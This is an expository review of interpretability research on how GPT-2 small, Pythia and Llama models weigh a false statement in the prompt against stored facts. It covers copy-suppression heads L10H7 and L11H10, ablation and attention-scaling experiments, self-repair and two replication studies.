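| GPT-2 small | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0, L10H10 (also L7H2, L7H10) | L10H7, L11H10 |
| Pythia-6.9B | L15H17 | L17H28, L20H18, L21H8 |

Ortu and colleagues then checked where these heads read from. At the last position, all of the most active heads attend strongly to the false answer, "Google", whichever answer they favour. The copying heads have to read "Google" in order to copy it. The heads that favour the true answer, "Apple", also attend to "Google" rather than "iPhone". This is unexpected, because Geva and colleagues found heads extracting stored facts from the position of the subject, which here is "iPhone".

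### Lowering "Google" without raising "Apple"

The two contributions to the margin explain why. Copying heads in layers 7 to 10 read "Google" from the first sentence and raise its logit at the last position. L10H7 and L11H10 read the same word but lower its logit, by 1.13 and 1.05 on average. No other head lowers it nearly as much. These two heads don't particularly raise Apple's logit, and their contributions to it are below the average for heads in layers 10 and 11. They reduce Google's lead, and Apple ends up on top if the copying heads had not made that lead too large.

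The comparison with other heads is necessary because adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A contribution of −1.13 to Google would have no effect if the head also lowered every other token's logit by 1.13. L10H7 and L11H10 are unusual because they lower Google's logit much further than any other head does, while their contribution to Apple is only somewhat low.

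Head L11H10 lowers Google's logit slightly less than L10H7 does but accounts for a larger share of the negative margin. It must therefore contribute more to Apple's logit than L10H7 does, by more than 0.08 if all these averages are on the same scale.

Ortu and colleagues suggest that the heads read from "Google" because this makes it easier to lower Google's logit without also lowering Apple's. This seems plausible, since a head that writes roughly the opposite of the word it reads can lower any word's logit without information about who developed the iPhone. Ortu and colleagues cite earlier work which found that these two heads suppress copying in GPT-2 small. Campregher and colleagues later found that the heads that favour the fact also lower the true answer when the prompt states it. Wiegman, Perotti and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, also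 reinterpret the heads as regulators of copying, but conclude that they penalise copying false information and reward copying true information.

On any of these readings, "factual" describes the heads' effect on the outcome, not how they produce it. The experiment therefore explains much more about copying and what suppresses it than about recall. In the 4% of prompts where GPT-2 small gives the true answer, something other than these two heads must have raised that answer above the rest of the vocabulary.

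### Removing the two heads

When Ortu and colleagues ablated L10H7 and L11H10 together, the share of factual answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%, or from about 413 prompts to 65.

It is less clear exactly what the original ablation removed. Campregher and colleagues adapted the published code and counted 412 factual answers with the model unchanged, but 65 when they set only two attention weights to zero, those from the last position to the false answer in L10H7 and L11H10. The match with the original result suggests that the original ablation also removed just these two weights and left the rest of each head's output in place. If so, the result is more specific than it sounds, because it ties the loss of factual answers to what the heads read at "Google".

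The relative fall is large, about 84%, and confirms that the two heads contribute to the few factual answers the model gives. It can't show whether they recall the fact or suppress the copy, because either would produce the same fall. It also reveals little about the other 96% of prompts, where the model already answered "Google". Removing the heads could have made the model far more confident in "Google" without changing any of those answers.

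*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) shows this problem in the same model. GPT-2 small got 0% of a set of arithmetic questions right, so no ablation could have lowered its score. It scored 99.5% on a copying task, where removing a head can lower the model's confidence without changing its answers. The log-probability of the right answer remained informative in both cases. The same kind of measure would show the effect of the two heads on all 10,000 Redefine prompts, not only on the roughly 350 where the answer flipped.

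Huang also used one half of the examples to choose five heads that mattered for copying, then zeroed them on the other half. This lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412, compared with an average of 0.029 for randomly drawn heads. Without a comparison like this, it is hard to tell how much of the fall to 0.65% would have come from removing any two heads in the last layers.

None of Huang's five heads (L0H0, L0H7, L0H10, L1H3 and L11H0) appears in the table above, even though Huang's task was similar to what the second sentence of a Redefine prompt requires. The model had to complete sequences of four common words that had already appeared once in the prompt. The methods measure different things, since logit attribution finds the heads that write an answer directly into the last position, while ablation also finds heads that prepare information for other heads to use. Early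 heads may be needed for everything the model does, and Huang found no robust evidence that the effect of these five was specific to copying. Still, the heads in the table are best read as the ones that write for or against the false answer, not as a full list of the heads that copying depends on.

### Multiplying two attention weights by five

If L10H7 and L11H10 suppress copying of the false answer, strengthening them should produce more factual answers. Ortu and colleagues multiplied the post-softmax attention weight from the last position to the false answer by α in both heads, and did the same in L17H28, L20H18 and L21H8 of Pythia-6.9B. They tried α = 2, 5, 10 and 100 and report results for α = 5. Factual answers rose from 4% to about 50% in GPT-2 small and from 30% to about 50% in Pythia.

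If L10H7's entire effect on Google came from attending to the word "Google", α = 5 would change its contribution from −1.13 to −5.65. The actual change will differ somewhat, because the final normalisation rescales everything and because L11H10's attention, one layer later, depends on a residual stream that L10H7 has already altered.

Campregher and colleagues counted the factual answers of GPT-2 small at each value of α, out of 10,000 prompts:

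| α | Factual answers |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 65 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 412 |
| 2 | 1,377 |
| 5 | 5,032 |
| 10 | 5,274 |
| 100 | 70 |

The steady rise as α goes from 0 to 5 is better evidence than the ablation alone, because the same two weights move the result in both directions. The best α in this rerun was 10, not 5, though the difference is small. At 100, the altered heads overwhelm everything else in the residual stream and the model mostly gives neither answer. As a control, Campregher and colleagues scaled randomly chosen heads in the same layers, and for α up to 10 the model mostly still gave the false answer. The effect therefore comes from these particular heads, not from scaling attention in general. Wiegman and colleagues found that strengthening several of the heads together can increase factual answers by more than their separate effects would suggest, and that also weakening the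 copying heads adds to the gain.

Ortu and colleagues stress that they change only two entries in the attention maps of a model with 117 million parameters. This comparison makes the change look smaller than it is, because attention weights are not parameters. The model computes them afresh for every prompt, and in a prompt of 15 tokens the last position has 144 heads × 15 tokens = 2,160 of them. Two out of 2,160 is still very few, but the experimenters multiply the weight on "Google" to suppress that word because they already know it is the false answer. The intervention therefore can't serve as a general way of making a model resist false statements.

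It also does not show that the model recalls more. Once Google's logit is low enough, the model outputs the token with the next-highest logit, which is often the true answer. The true answer may rank that high because the model has recalled it, or because the subject contains it, as in many of the GPT-2 prompts.

Yu and colleagues had gained only seven points by scaling up their memory head. Ortu and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the difference: they used a broader range of subjects, which let them pick out fewer and more specialised heads; their prompts had a different form; and they changed attention in a more focused way. The last reason is the easiest to connect to what the heads do. If a memory head works by suppressing the words it attends to, scaling its whole output may suppress useful words as well, whereas the Redefine intervention amplifies only the part of the head's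 output that comes from the false answer.

The contrast is also smaller than it looks from the GPT-2 figures. GPT-2 small started from 4% and Pythia-1.4B from 43%, so GPT-2 small had far more room to improve. In Pythia-6.9B, which is closer to the model Yu and colleagues used, scaling three heads gained about 20 points.

### Similar answers, larger models

The last experiment varied the false answer without modifying the model. Ortu and colleagues used Word2Vec, an older model that represents each word as a vector of 300 numbers, to measure how similar the true and false answers were. Words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. They sorted the prompts into ten equal groups by the cosine similarity of the two answers' vectors and counted the factual answers in each group. The more similar the two answers were, the more often the models gave the true one. This held for every model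 size they tested, and larger models generally showed a stronger relationship and gave more factual answers overall.

One might have expected the opposite, since a far-fetched answer ought to be easier to reject than a plausible one. Ortu and colleagues connect the result to larger models' greater capacity to store and retrieve facts, which could explain the difference between model sizes but not why similarity matters in the first place. The way logits work suggests one explanation. The difference between the two logits is

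logit of Google − logit of Apple = x · (u_Google − u_Apple)

where x is the final vector and the two u's are the tokens' columns in the unembedding matrix. If the columns are similar, their difference is short, and whatever pushes x towards "Google" pushes it towards "Apple" almost as much. Copying then gives the false answer only a small lead, which a modest amount of recall or suppression can overturn. This assumes that words with similar Word2Vec vectors also have similar columns in GPT-2 and Pythia, which is likely but not certain.

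The groups may also differ in subject matter. If pairs of company names tend to be more alike than pairs of other answers, the most similar groups will contain many product names, which often include the company's name. Comparing similar and dissimilar pairs within one kind of fact would separate the two explanations.

Ortu and colleagues mention the small size of GPT-2, their main subject, as a limitation. They found that the competition intensifies as models grow, but warn that the trend might reverse beyond some size, as other trends with model size have. They also left open whether suppressing the false answer is still the main way models reach factual answers when the models are larger or the prompts are of other kinds. When Dotsinski and colleagues tried the same kind of intervention on Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, it had only a mild effect.

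## Head L10H7 of GPT-2 small: how it suppresses a word about to be copied

L10H7 and L11H10, the two heads that most favour the true answer in GPT-2 small's Redefine prompts, had already puzzled researchers in a task without false statements. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. For instance, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end in "Mary". GPT-2 small gives the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one in 99.3% of such sentences, and the average difference is 3.56. Three heads that Wang and colleagues call name movers, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, do most of the final copying by attending to the correct name and raising its logit. All three also copy the false answer in the Redefine experiment.

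L10H7 and L11H10 also attend to "Mary", but they lower its logit. When Wang and colleagues replaced either head's output with its output for unrelated names, the right answer's lead grew. They also calculated what the two heads would output if they attended to a single name. In 98% of cases, that name was among the five tokens the heads lowered most, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues called the heads negative name movers and guessed that they make the prediction less confident because training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

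Olsson and colleagues had noted heads that do the reverse of induction heads. In a repeated sequence, these heads find the token that followed the current one last time and lower its logit. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, call them anti-induction heads. Across several models, they found that heads that strongly lowered the correct name's logit also tended to strongly lower the logit of the next token in a repeated random sequence. L10H7 ranked first on both measures. Random tokens contain no names or grammar, so the head's behaviour can't be specific to sentences about Mary and John. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports a head of this kind in GPT-2 Medium.

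### Three steps in one sentence

McDougall and colleagues explain both oddities with one mechanism they call copy suppression. Their example prompt is "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war".

First, components in the earlier layers predict "love", a word that is already in the prompt (prior copying). L10H7 then attends from the last position back to "love" (attention). Finally, it lowers the logit of "love" (suppression), which makes "war" more probable. The head doesn't need to store the proverb, but other components have to supply "war".

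To see how much of the head's work follows this pattern, McDougall and colleagues replaced its output with its average on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training text. They sampled from the 5% of predictions where the head had the greatest effect, which account for half of its benefit to the model. All three steps appeared in 80% of the sample: a word from the text was among the model's ten most likely predictions just before the head, was one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and was among the ten tokens the head suppressed most. In "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", for example, the earlier layers predict a second "Adobe", but the next word is "passwords".

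The head improves GPT-2's predictions on average, but it makes them worse almost as often as better. This is expected because the head makes copied words less likely, and many copied words, such as "Mary", are correct.

### What the weights show

A head's OV circuit determines what it writes after reading a token. McDougall and colleagues calculated L10H7's output for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, as if the head attended to that token alone. For 84.7% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose scores the head lowered most. The exceptions include many function words, such as "of", "the" and "to". One occurrence of such a word is weak evidence that it will appear again soon, so it may not be useful for earlier heads to copy it.

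The result also holds in ordinary text. When the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten that the head lowered most in 78% of cases. Often the token it lowered most was a close variant, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons", so L10H7 seems to suppress a word along with its other forms.

The QK circuit determines where the head attends. McDougall and colleagues used each token's unembedding vector as a query, as if the model's state at the last position consisted only of a prediction of that token. They compared this query with the keys of all tokens in the vocabulary. For 95.7% of tokens, the best match was the token's own key.

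The head looks for earlier copies of the word the model is about to predict. At the end of the iPhone prompt, for example, the current word is "by", but the head looks for "Google" because the model is predicting "Google". A head that matched the current word with earlier copies of itself would be hard to tell apart from this one, because GPT-2 reads and predicts tokens with the same matrix. McDougall and colleagues tested this alternative by building the query from a token the model had read instead of one it was about to predict, and the match became much poorer.

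### How much of the head this explains

These calculations use artificial inputs with one token at a time. To test the explanation on real text, McDougall and colleagues removed everything L10H7 does except copy suppression and measured how much of the head's effect remained.

A head's output is a sum with one term for each position it reads. The experiment kept the terms for the 5% of tokens in the text that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, according to the logit lens, and replaced all others with averages. From each remaining term, it kept only the part that lowers the score of the token the head read. In the proverb, this leaves the part that lowers the score of "love" after the head reads "love".

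They compared the model's predictions before and after this change using the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical. They also measured the divergence after replacing the head's whole direct effect on the output with an average. The share of the effect explained is

1 − (average divergence with only copy suppression kept) / (average divergence with the direct effect removed).

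The ratio was 0.231, so copy suppression explains 76.9% of the head's effect. Restricting only what the head writes preserves 81.1% of the effect, and restricting only where it reads preserves 95.2%. In the 1% of predictions where the head matters most, copy suppression explains 88.1% of its effect.

The figure depends on how one measures the effect. McDougall and colleagues also measured the change in the model's loss, its penalty for giving the right word a low probability. Copy suppression accounted for 82% of the head's average benefit, but only 45% of the effect when they counted helpful and harmful changes alike. The method is also somewhat lenient, because for many other late heads, either restriction alone left more than half of the effect in place. None of those heads scored as high as L10H7 on the full test, though.

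A more serious limitation is that the test keeps the attention weights the head produced, so it shows more about what the head does with a predicted word than about why the head attends to it. When McDougall and colleagues recalculated the attention using only how strongly the model was predicting each word in the text, they recovered just 25% of the effect. Including related word forms and fitting two numbers for every token in the vocabulary raised this to 61%. In 39 of the 57 worst remaining failures, the head attended most to a capitalised word. The answers in Redefine prompts are mostly names, so the head probably doesn't attend to "Google" only because the model is predicting it.

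### When there is nothing left to suppress

Copy suppression helps explain a surprising result from the study of names. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of all three name movers with averages, the lead of the right name fell by only 5%, because later heads made up for the loss, an effect researchers call self-repair.

L10H7 contributes to self-repair by suppressing a word less when the name movers are removed. Suppose, with invented figures, that the name movers add 2.0 to Mary's logit and L10H7 subtracts 1.2, for a total of +0.8. Without the name movers, the model barely predicts "Mary", so L10H7 hardly attends to it and subtracts only 0.2. The total falls from +0.8 to −0.2, a drop of 1.0, which is half of what the name movers were contributing.

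McDougall and colleagues confirmed that the name movers control the two negative heads in this way. When they replaced the name movers' input to the negative heads with input from sentences about other people, the negative heads attended about equally to "Mary" and "John".

A later head's share of self-repair is the change in how much it adds to Mary's lead when the name movers are removed, divided by the sum of these changes across all later heads. L10H7 and L11H10 together accounted for 39%. Much of the rest came from backup heads. Unlike L10H7 and L11H10, these attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it. When the copying stops, they attend to it more and raise its logit.

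The two negative heads also compensate for each other. Once L10H7 has lowered a word, L11H10 has less to suppress, so removing L10H7 alone often makes L11H10 suppress the word more. Ortu and colleagues removed both heads together, which avoids this problem. For the same reason, the effects of strengthening both heads shouldn't be additive.

Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network so that it learns not to depend on any one part. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They used 1,209 facts from CounterFact with no contradiction in the prompt, so their results concern recall directly. After they removed one attention layer, a later one contributed more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the leading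 token's logit, lowered it less. For the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) showed that self-repair also occurs in ordinary text when individual heads are removed from models in several families. The repair is generally incomplete, but it varies greatly from one prediction to the next and sometimes more than makes up for the lost effect. Perhaps 30% of it comes from the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its own size. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, and dividing by a smaller number increases the effect of everything that remains.

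A small drop after an ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component does little. Logit attribution measures a head's contribution in the intact model, but the effect of an ablation also includes how later components adjust to the head's removal. In a Redefine prompt, removing a copying head should lower Google's logit by less than attribution suggests, because L10H7 then suppresses "Google" less. This may be one reason why the five heads Huang found by ablation included none of the main copying heads Ortu and colleagues found by attribution.

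### What this means for a false statement in the prompt

L10H7 suppresses "Google" at the end of the iPhone prompt because earlier heads have made the model predict it and the word appears earlier in the prompt. This process does not use the fact that Apple developed the iPhone, or any sign that the first sentence is false. This explains why the head also suppresses the true answer when the prompt states it, as Campregher and colleagues found.

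The head favours the fact because the experiment's prompts contain the false answer but usually not the true one, so the head can attend to and suppress only the false one, here "Google". If the subject contains the true answer, as "Nintendo DS Lite" does, and the model is predicting "Nintendo", L10H7 could attend to that word and suppress the true answer as well.

The QK result also does not require the prediction to come from copying. L10H7 should respond in much the same way to a word the model has recalled, provided the word also appears in the prompt. It would then suppress both recalled and copied words, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a memory head.

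It is unclear how far this carries over to larger models. McDougall and colleagues found a weaker form of copy suppression in Pythia. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that copy-suppression heads lower the logit by about 1.1 in a model with 410 million parameters, or about 25% of the right answer's lead, but by only 0.2, or about 5%, in one with 12 billion. If the same holds for prompts with false statements, large models must have another way to reach the true answer. This weaker suppression would also help explain why intervening on such heads had only a mild effect in Llama 3.1 8B.

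### Lowering a correct answer when nothing conflicts

GPT-2 small also lowers the probability of correct answers that appear nowhere in the prompt, which copy suppression can't explain. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, used prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is", with 15 wordings for each of 15 countries. Two heads, L9H8 and L10H0, copy "France" to the last position, and at layer 10 "Paris" becomes more probable than "France" as the next word. By the end of the last layer, both words are much less probable.

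L10H7 and L11H10 cause part of the drop in "France". When Lv and colleagues removed the information about the country from the two heads' outputs, "France" dropped less at layer 10, while "Paris" became only slightly more probable. This fits copy suppression well, since "France" is in the prompt and "Paris" is not.

Lv and colleagues attribute the fall of "Paris" to two other processes in the last layer. Most of the layer's attention heads attend to the first token of the prompt, and some of them write very common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma, which dilutes the answer. The last MLP then pushes the residual stream towards an average of all tokens, weighted by how often they occur. When Lv and colleagues both stopped the heads from reading earlier positions and subtracted the constant part of the MLP's output, the probability of the right capital rose from 5.5% to 25.9%.

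They interpret this as protection against overconfidence, similar to the hedging that Wang and colleagues suspected in the negative heads. The drop in the last layer also appeared in other models, up to the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, but they could check their explanation of the MLP only in the GPT-2 family.

Raising the logits of common words makes both "Apple" and "Google" less probable without changing the difference between their logits. A low final probability for "Apple" is therefore poor evidence that the model failed to recall it or that "Google" displaced it.

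### Copying develops before suppression

Researchers don't yet know why training produces heads like L10H7. McDougall and colleagues suggest that such heads may limit overconfidence, correct careless copying by earlier heads, or cancel a side effect of using one matrix for both reading and predicting tokens. The side effect can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia uses separate matrices and still shows some copy suppression. The team proposed testing the idea about careless copying by checking whether suppression appears in training at the same time as copying.

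*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) examined this development by testing Pythia models saved at different points in training on the same kind of sentence about Mary and John. Early on, the models chose the wrong name more often than the right one. After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, Pythia-160M chose the right name in only 31.7% of sentences, although its predictions of ordinary text were steadily improving. It later recovered and chose the right name almost every time.

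Copying caused part of the early failure. Dahiya and Blondin used one set of prompts to select heads that harmed the right answer, then tested those heads on another set. Replacing the heads' outputs with averages from sentences without a repeated name raised the right name's logit relative to the wrong name's by 0.80 in Pythia-160M, 0.29 in Pythia-410M and 0.38 in Pythia-1B. When they changed which name the heads read at the first mention of "John", the heads' contribution shifted towards the new name, as expected if the heads copy what they read.

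L8H9, the head that most suppresses the repeated name in the fully trained Pythia-160M, was nearly inactive at this stage. It gave the second "John" less than 1% of its attention and barely changed the logit for "John". A thousand steps later it gave that word 85% of its attention, and this rose to 93% by the end of training.

Dahiya and Blondin then copied the head's final weights into the early model and changed nothing else. On average, the model then preferred the right name, and the change produced 35% of the improvement that the rest of training brings. The figures were 68% for Pythia-410M and 41% for Pythia-1B, so this one head accounts for much but not all of the recovery.

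L8H9 may not work the way L10H7 does. It helps the right answer by lowering the score of the repeated name, whereas L10H7 lowers the score of the right name in the same task. L8H9's attention to the second "John" resembles that of another group of heads in GPT-2 small, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name. A head can also lower the scores of copied tokens without responding to a prediction. In the small models of *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), the suppressing head works in parallel with the copying head and has no access to its output.

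The order of development fits the idea that suppression corrects copying but doesn't establish it. Dahiya and Blondin suggest that suppression may become useful only once the model has begun to copy, or that the order may come from the training data. Distinguishing these explanations would require changing how copying develops during training and observing the effect on suppression.

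## Two reruns of the Redefine experiment: true statements, other wordings, other subjects and Llama 3.1 8B

If head L10H7 suppresses whatever word GPT-2 small is about to copy, it should do so whether the statement in the prompt is true or false. Campregher and colleagues tested this in 2025 by rerunning the Redefine experiment with the true answer in the first sentence. That same year, Dotsinski and colleagues reran it with a question in place of the repeated sentence, and with the newer Llama 3.1 8B. Both teams also varied the prompts' opening words and sorted the prompts by subject.

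Both reruns reproduced the main results of Ortu and colleagues for GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B, including the increase in factual answers from boosting a few late attention heads. The reruns are not fully independent, because both teams worked at the University of Amsterdam with the same co-author, Maria Heuss, and started from the original code. Dotsinski and colleagues had to collect that code from several branches of a repository and correct errors in it.

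### True statements in the prompt

The altered prompts have the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Campregher and colleagues boosted the same heads as in the original experiment, again strengthening only their attention to the answer in the first sentence. Boosting these heads should make the model give fewer correct answers, such as "Apple", if they suppress copying in general, but should have little effect if they suppress only statements that contradict its stored facts.

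Correct answers became less frequent as α increased. GPT-2 small gave the true answer less than 90% of the time at α = 5 and less than 70% at α = 10. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at α = 10, and its wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also". This drop is expected from the copy suppression that McDougall and colleagues found in L10H7, because that suppression doesn't depend on whether the copied word is true.

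A strong boost can damage a model in ways unrelated to a head's normal role. That is probably not the main cause here, because correct answers already declined at values of α up to 5, and boosting random heads by up to 10 had left most answers to the original prompts unchanged. The heads could still attend selectively, giving a false answer more attention than a true one and writing against both. But they must already have been giving "Apple" some attention before the boost, because multiplying a weight near zero by five gives another weight near zero.

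The same boost overturned far more false answers than true ones. At α = 5 it overturned nearly half of the false answers in the original GPT-2 prompts but left most of the true answers unchanged. A simpler explanation than selectivity is that the heads have a larger lead to overcome when the first sentence is true, because recall and copying both raise "Apple". True answers also have no strong runner-up, whereas "Apple" is often in second place when the model is about to write "Google".

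The loss of correct answers is hard to reconcile with the conclusion of Wiegman and colleagues that these heads reward copying true information. The disagreement may come from prompts whose subject contains the answer. When the heads lower "Google", the model becomes more likely to write "Nintendo" after "Nintendo DS Lite", which can look like a reward for copying the truth even if the heads did nothing to "Nintendo". Wiegman and colleagues also measured logits after a softmax, where lowering one token raises others.

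### Answers that the subject gives away

A model can complete "Nintendo DS Lite was developed by" by copying "Nintendo" from the subject, even if it hasn't stored the fact. The true answer is part of the subject in 6,229 of the 10,000 GPT-2 prompts, and Campregher and colleagues analysed these separately from the other 3,771.

At α = 10, GPT-2 small gave the true answer in 71% of the prompts whose subject contains it and in 23% of the rest. These were roughly 4,420 and 870 true answers, so about five-sixths of the model's true answers under the boost came from prompts whose subject contains the answer. When the subject didn't contain the answer, 45% of the outputs were neither the true answer nor the false one.

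With a leaked answer, the word that wins once the boost has lowered "Google" is often a name the model can copy from the subject. Both competing words then appear in the prompt, so the contest may involve no recall. The intervention also favours the leaked name because it strengthens the heads' attention only to the false answer, so the heads don't suppress "Nintendo" any more than before.

Leakage can't explain the whole gain. The unaltered model gave 412 factual answers in total. Even if all of them had come from the 3,771 prompts without a leaked answer, they would make up only 11% of that group, so the boost at least doubled the share of factual answers there. On some of these prompts GPT-2 small evidently ranked the true answer just below the false one, although a common answer such as "English" could also be correct by chance.

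Pythia-6.9B depends less on leaked answers than GPT-2 small does. Only 2,855 of its prompts contain one, and the difference between prompts with and without a leaked answer was much smaller. In the prompts without one, the boost raised factual answers from about 30% to about 40%. Pythia therefore seems to recall many of these facts, but the gain is about half the 20 points that Ortu and colleagues reported for all prompts.

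Campregher and colleagues suggest that leaked answers are so common in the GPT-2 data because of how the original team selected the facts. A small model can recall few facts, so those it completes correctly will often be ones whose subject reveals the answer. The audit by Dotsinski and colleagues complicates this explanation, because GPT-2 small failed to complete 4,821 of the 10,000 facts correctly even without a contradiction. When the model favors the false answer for one of these facts, that doesn't show that copying overrode a recalled fact.

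To repair this, Dotsinski and colleagues pooled the prompts for both models and selected again. For each model they kept only the facts it completed correctly, and only the prompts that it then answered with one of the two tokens. This left 6,098 prompts for GPT-2 small and 10,697 for Pythia-6.9B. On the repaired set GPT-2 small gave the true answer in 4.98% of prompts, compared with 4.13% in the original data. Multiplying the two attention weights by 5 raised this to 46%, compared with about 50%. (Dotsinski and colleagues call this step an "ablation", but it strengthens the heads.)

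The faulty selection therefore had little effect on the main results. However, the repair doesn't remove facts with leaked answers. Requiring a correct completion may even increase their share, because they are the easiest to complete.

### Repeating the sentence

The original prompts repeat a statement word for word. Campregher and colleagues varied the wording, using three forms: a plain sentence ("iPhone was developed by Google."), one with "Consider" ("Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google.") and one with "Many people know" ("Many people know iPhone. It was developed by Google."). They combined each form of the first statement with each form of its repetition and counted GPT-2 small's factual answers out of 10,000.

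| First sentence | Second sentence | Unaltered (α = 1) | α = 5 | α = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | Plain | 412 | 5,032 | 5,274 |
| Consider | Consider | 45 | 2,896 | 4,481 |
| Many people know | Many people know | 10 | 2,990 | 3,297 |
| Plain | Consider | 603 | 6,175 | 3,924 |
| Plain | Many people know | 749 | 6,066 | 3,474 |
| Consider | Plain | 2,186 | 7,651 | 5,427 |
| Consider | Many people know | 259 | 5,636 | 4,794 |
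| Many people know | Plain | 1,928 | 6,988 | 3,817 |
| Many people know | Consider | 761 | 6,126 | 3,264 |

Boosting L10H7 and L11H10 helped in all nine combinations, so the effect doesn't depend on one sentence pattern. The three pairs with matching sentences needed a stronger boost, producing the most factual answers at α = 10, while the six mismatched pairs did so at α = 5. According to Campregher and colleagues, an exact repetition activates the induction heads more strongly, so countering their copying takes more suppression.

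Repetition matters, but so does the order of the two forms. Without any boost, a plain sentence followed by the "Consider" form gave 603 factual answers, and the reverse order gave 2,186, although both orders repeat the same words ("was developed by") just before the answer. This is probably because the reverse order puts the subject itself, rather than the pronoun "It", right before those words, which may make the fact easier to recall.

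Dotsinski and colleagues removed the repetition by using a version of the T5 model to turn the second sentence into a question, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. What company developed iPhone? Answer:". GPT-2 small gave the true answer for 49.8% of these prompts, compared with 4.98% when the sentence was repeated. Rewording the prompt increased true answers about as much as boosting the two heads did.

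The two percentages come from different sets of prompts. For the questions, Dotsinski and colleagues kept only facts that the model could also give in answer to the question, and they added some new facts, making 4,329 prompts in total. Selection could therefore explain part of the rise, but it is unlikely to explain most of it. Most of the facts came from the repeated-sentence set, where GPT-2 small gave only 304 true answers, compared with 2,158 for the questions.

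They then boosted the heads in the question prompts as well. The reported share of factual answers rose to 94%, but that share leaves out every output that was neither of the two answers. False answers fell by 1,996, from 2,171 to 175, while true answers rose by only 593, from 2,158 to 2,751. The other 1,403 prompts, about 70% of the drop in false answers, now got some third word, as one would expect if the heads lower the false answer and add little to the true one.

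The question form also lowered the false answer's final logit by about 20% in GPT-2 small and by less than 10% in Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In Pythia, the true answer now had the higher logit on average. Dotsinski and colleagues take the smaller drops as a sign that larger models respond more to the meaning of a prompt and are less prone to blind repetition. The percentages only weakly support this, because adding a constant to every logit would change them without changing any probability. For example, a 10% drop from a logit of 20 is a drop of 2, which cuts the odds of "Google" over "Apple" by a factor of more than seven if the logit for "Apple" stays the same.

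*From Architecture to Output* (2026) also provides direct evidence against a general resistance to repetition. It compared nine models that use attention with five that use state-space layers, a different way of mixing information across the text. When a 31-line prompt contained a planted falsehood, the attention models repeated it 93.5% to 100% of the time, even about facts they had stored. The number of facts a model had stored was a poor predictor of whether it would follow the prompt over those facts.

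### The word before the colon

Ortu and colleagues opened every prompt with "Redefine". This could matter because the word can be read as an instruction to accept the new statement. Campregher and colleagues replaced it with nine other openings, from "Repeat" and "New fact" to "Pretend the following is true". The important heads of GPT-2 small kept favouring the same answer, and their strength varied only a little.

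Dotsinski and colleagues tried five words that invite doubt or checking. The percentages below are shares of the prompts that GPT-2 small answered with one of the two tokens.

| Opening | Factual answers, unaltered | Factual answers, α = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Redefine | 4.98% | 46.15% |
| Assess | 6.38% | 49.13% |
| Validate | 6.28% | 50.16% |
| Verify | 4.26% | 42.74% |
| Fact Check | 3.39% | 32.12% |
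| Review | 1.90% | 30.83% |

"Fact Check" made the model repeat the falsehood more often than "Redefine" did. Dotsinski and colleagues suggest that "Fact Check" and "Review" often begin the titles of articles that have found evidence for a claim, while "Assess" and "Validate" imply that the claim is uncertain. This would make sense for a base model, which only continues text. But changing the opening word shifts how often the unaltered model repeats the falsehood by less than five percentage points, far less than replacing the repeated sentence with a question does.

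They also conclude that the boost works better after some words than after others, because the gap between the best and worst word grows from about 4 points to about 19. But the gap shrinks when measured in odds (true answers divided by false ones). The odds after "Assess" are 3.5 times those after "Review" before the boost, and only 2.2 times afterwards. The boost multiplies the odds by 13 to 23 depending on the word, and by the most after "Review". So the opening word mainly changes the odds before the boost, and there is little sign that it determines how well the heads suppress the false answer.

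### What the question is about

Dotsinski and colleagues used an automatic classifier to sort the original GPT-2 prompts into 26 subject categories. Two categories, "Autos and Vehicles" and "Computers and Electronics", contain over half of the prompts. Nearly all the prompts in these two are about which company makes a product, and the product's name usually starts with the company's, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007".

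This affects one of the original findings about where the model holds the fact. Ortu and colleagues had seen the true answer's logit rise early at the subject. The pattern appears in "Autos and Vehicles", but in "Arts and Entertainment", where a typical question is about a celebrity's citizenship or a film's language, neither answer has a high logit at the subject. Dotsinski and colleagues conclude that the pattern is spurious and comes from leaked answers. This doesn't undermine Geva and colleagues' account of recall, because their evidence came from blocking attention to the subject as well as from the logit lens.

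The effect of boosting L10H7 and L11H10 also depended on the category. After the boost, the true answer won more often than the false one in the two product categories and in "Internet and Telecom", but the false answer still won most of the time in every other category. Dotsinski and colleagues then tried MQuAKE, another collection of facts, which has more questions about entertainment, sports and law. There the boost had little effect in most categories, and the number of false answers went up for "People and Society". But GPT-2 small had so few of these facts stored that only 228 of 8,346 prompts were usable. The computing category, for instance, had only nine prompts, and the number of true answers rose from 2 to 8.

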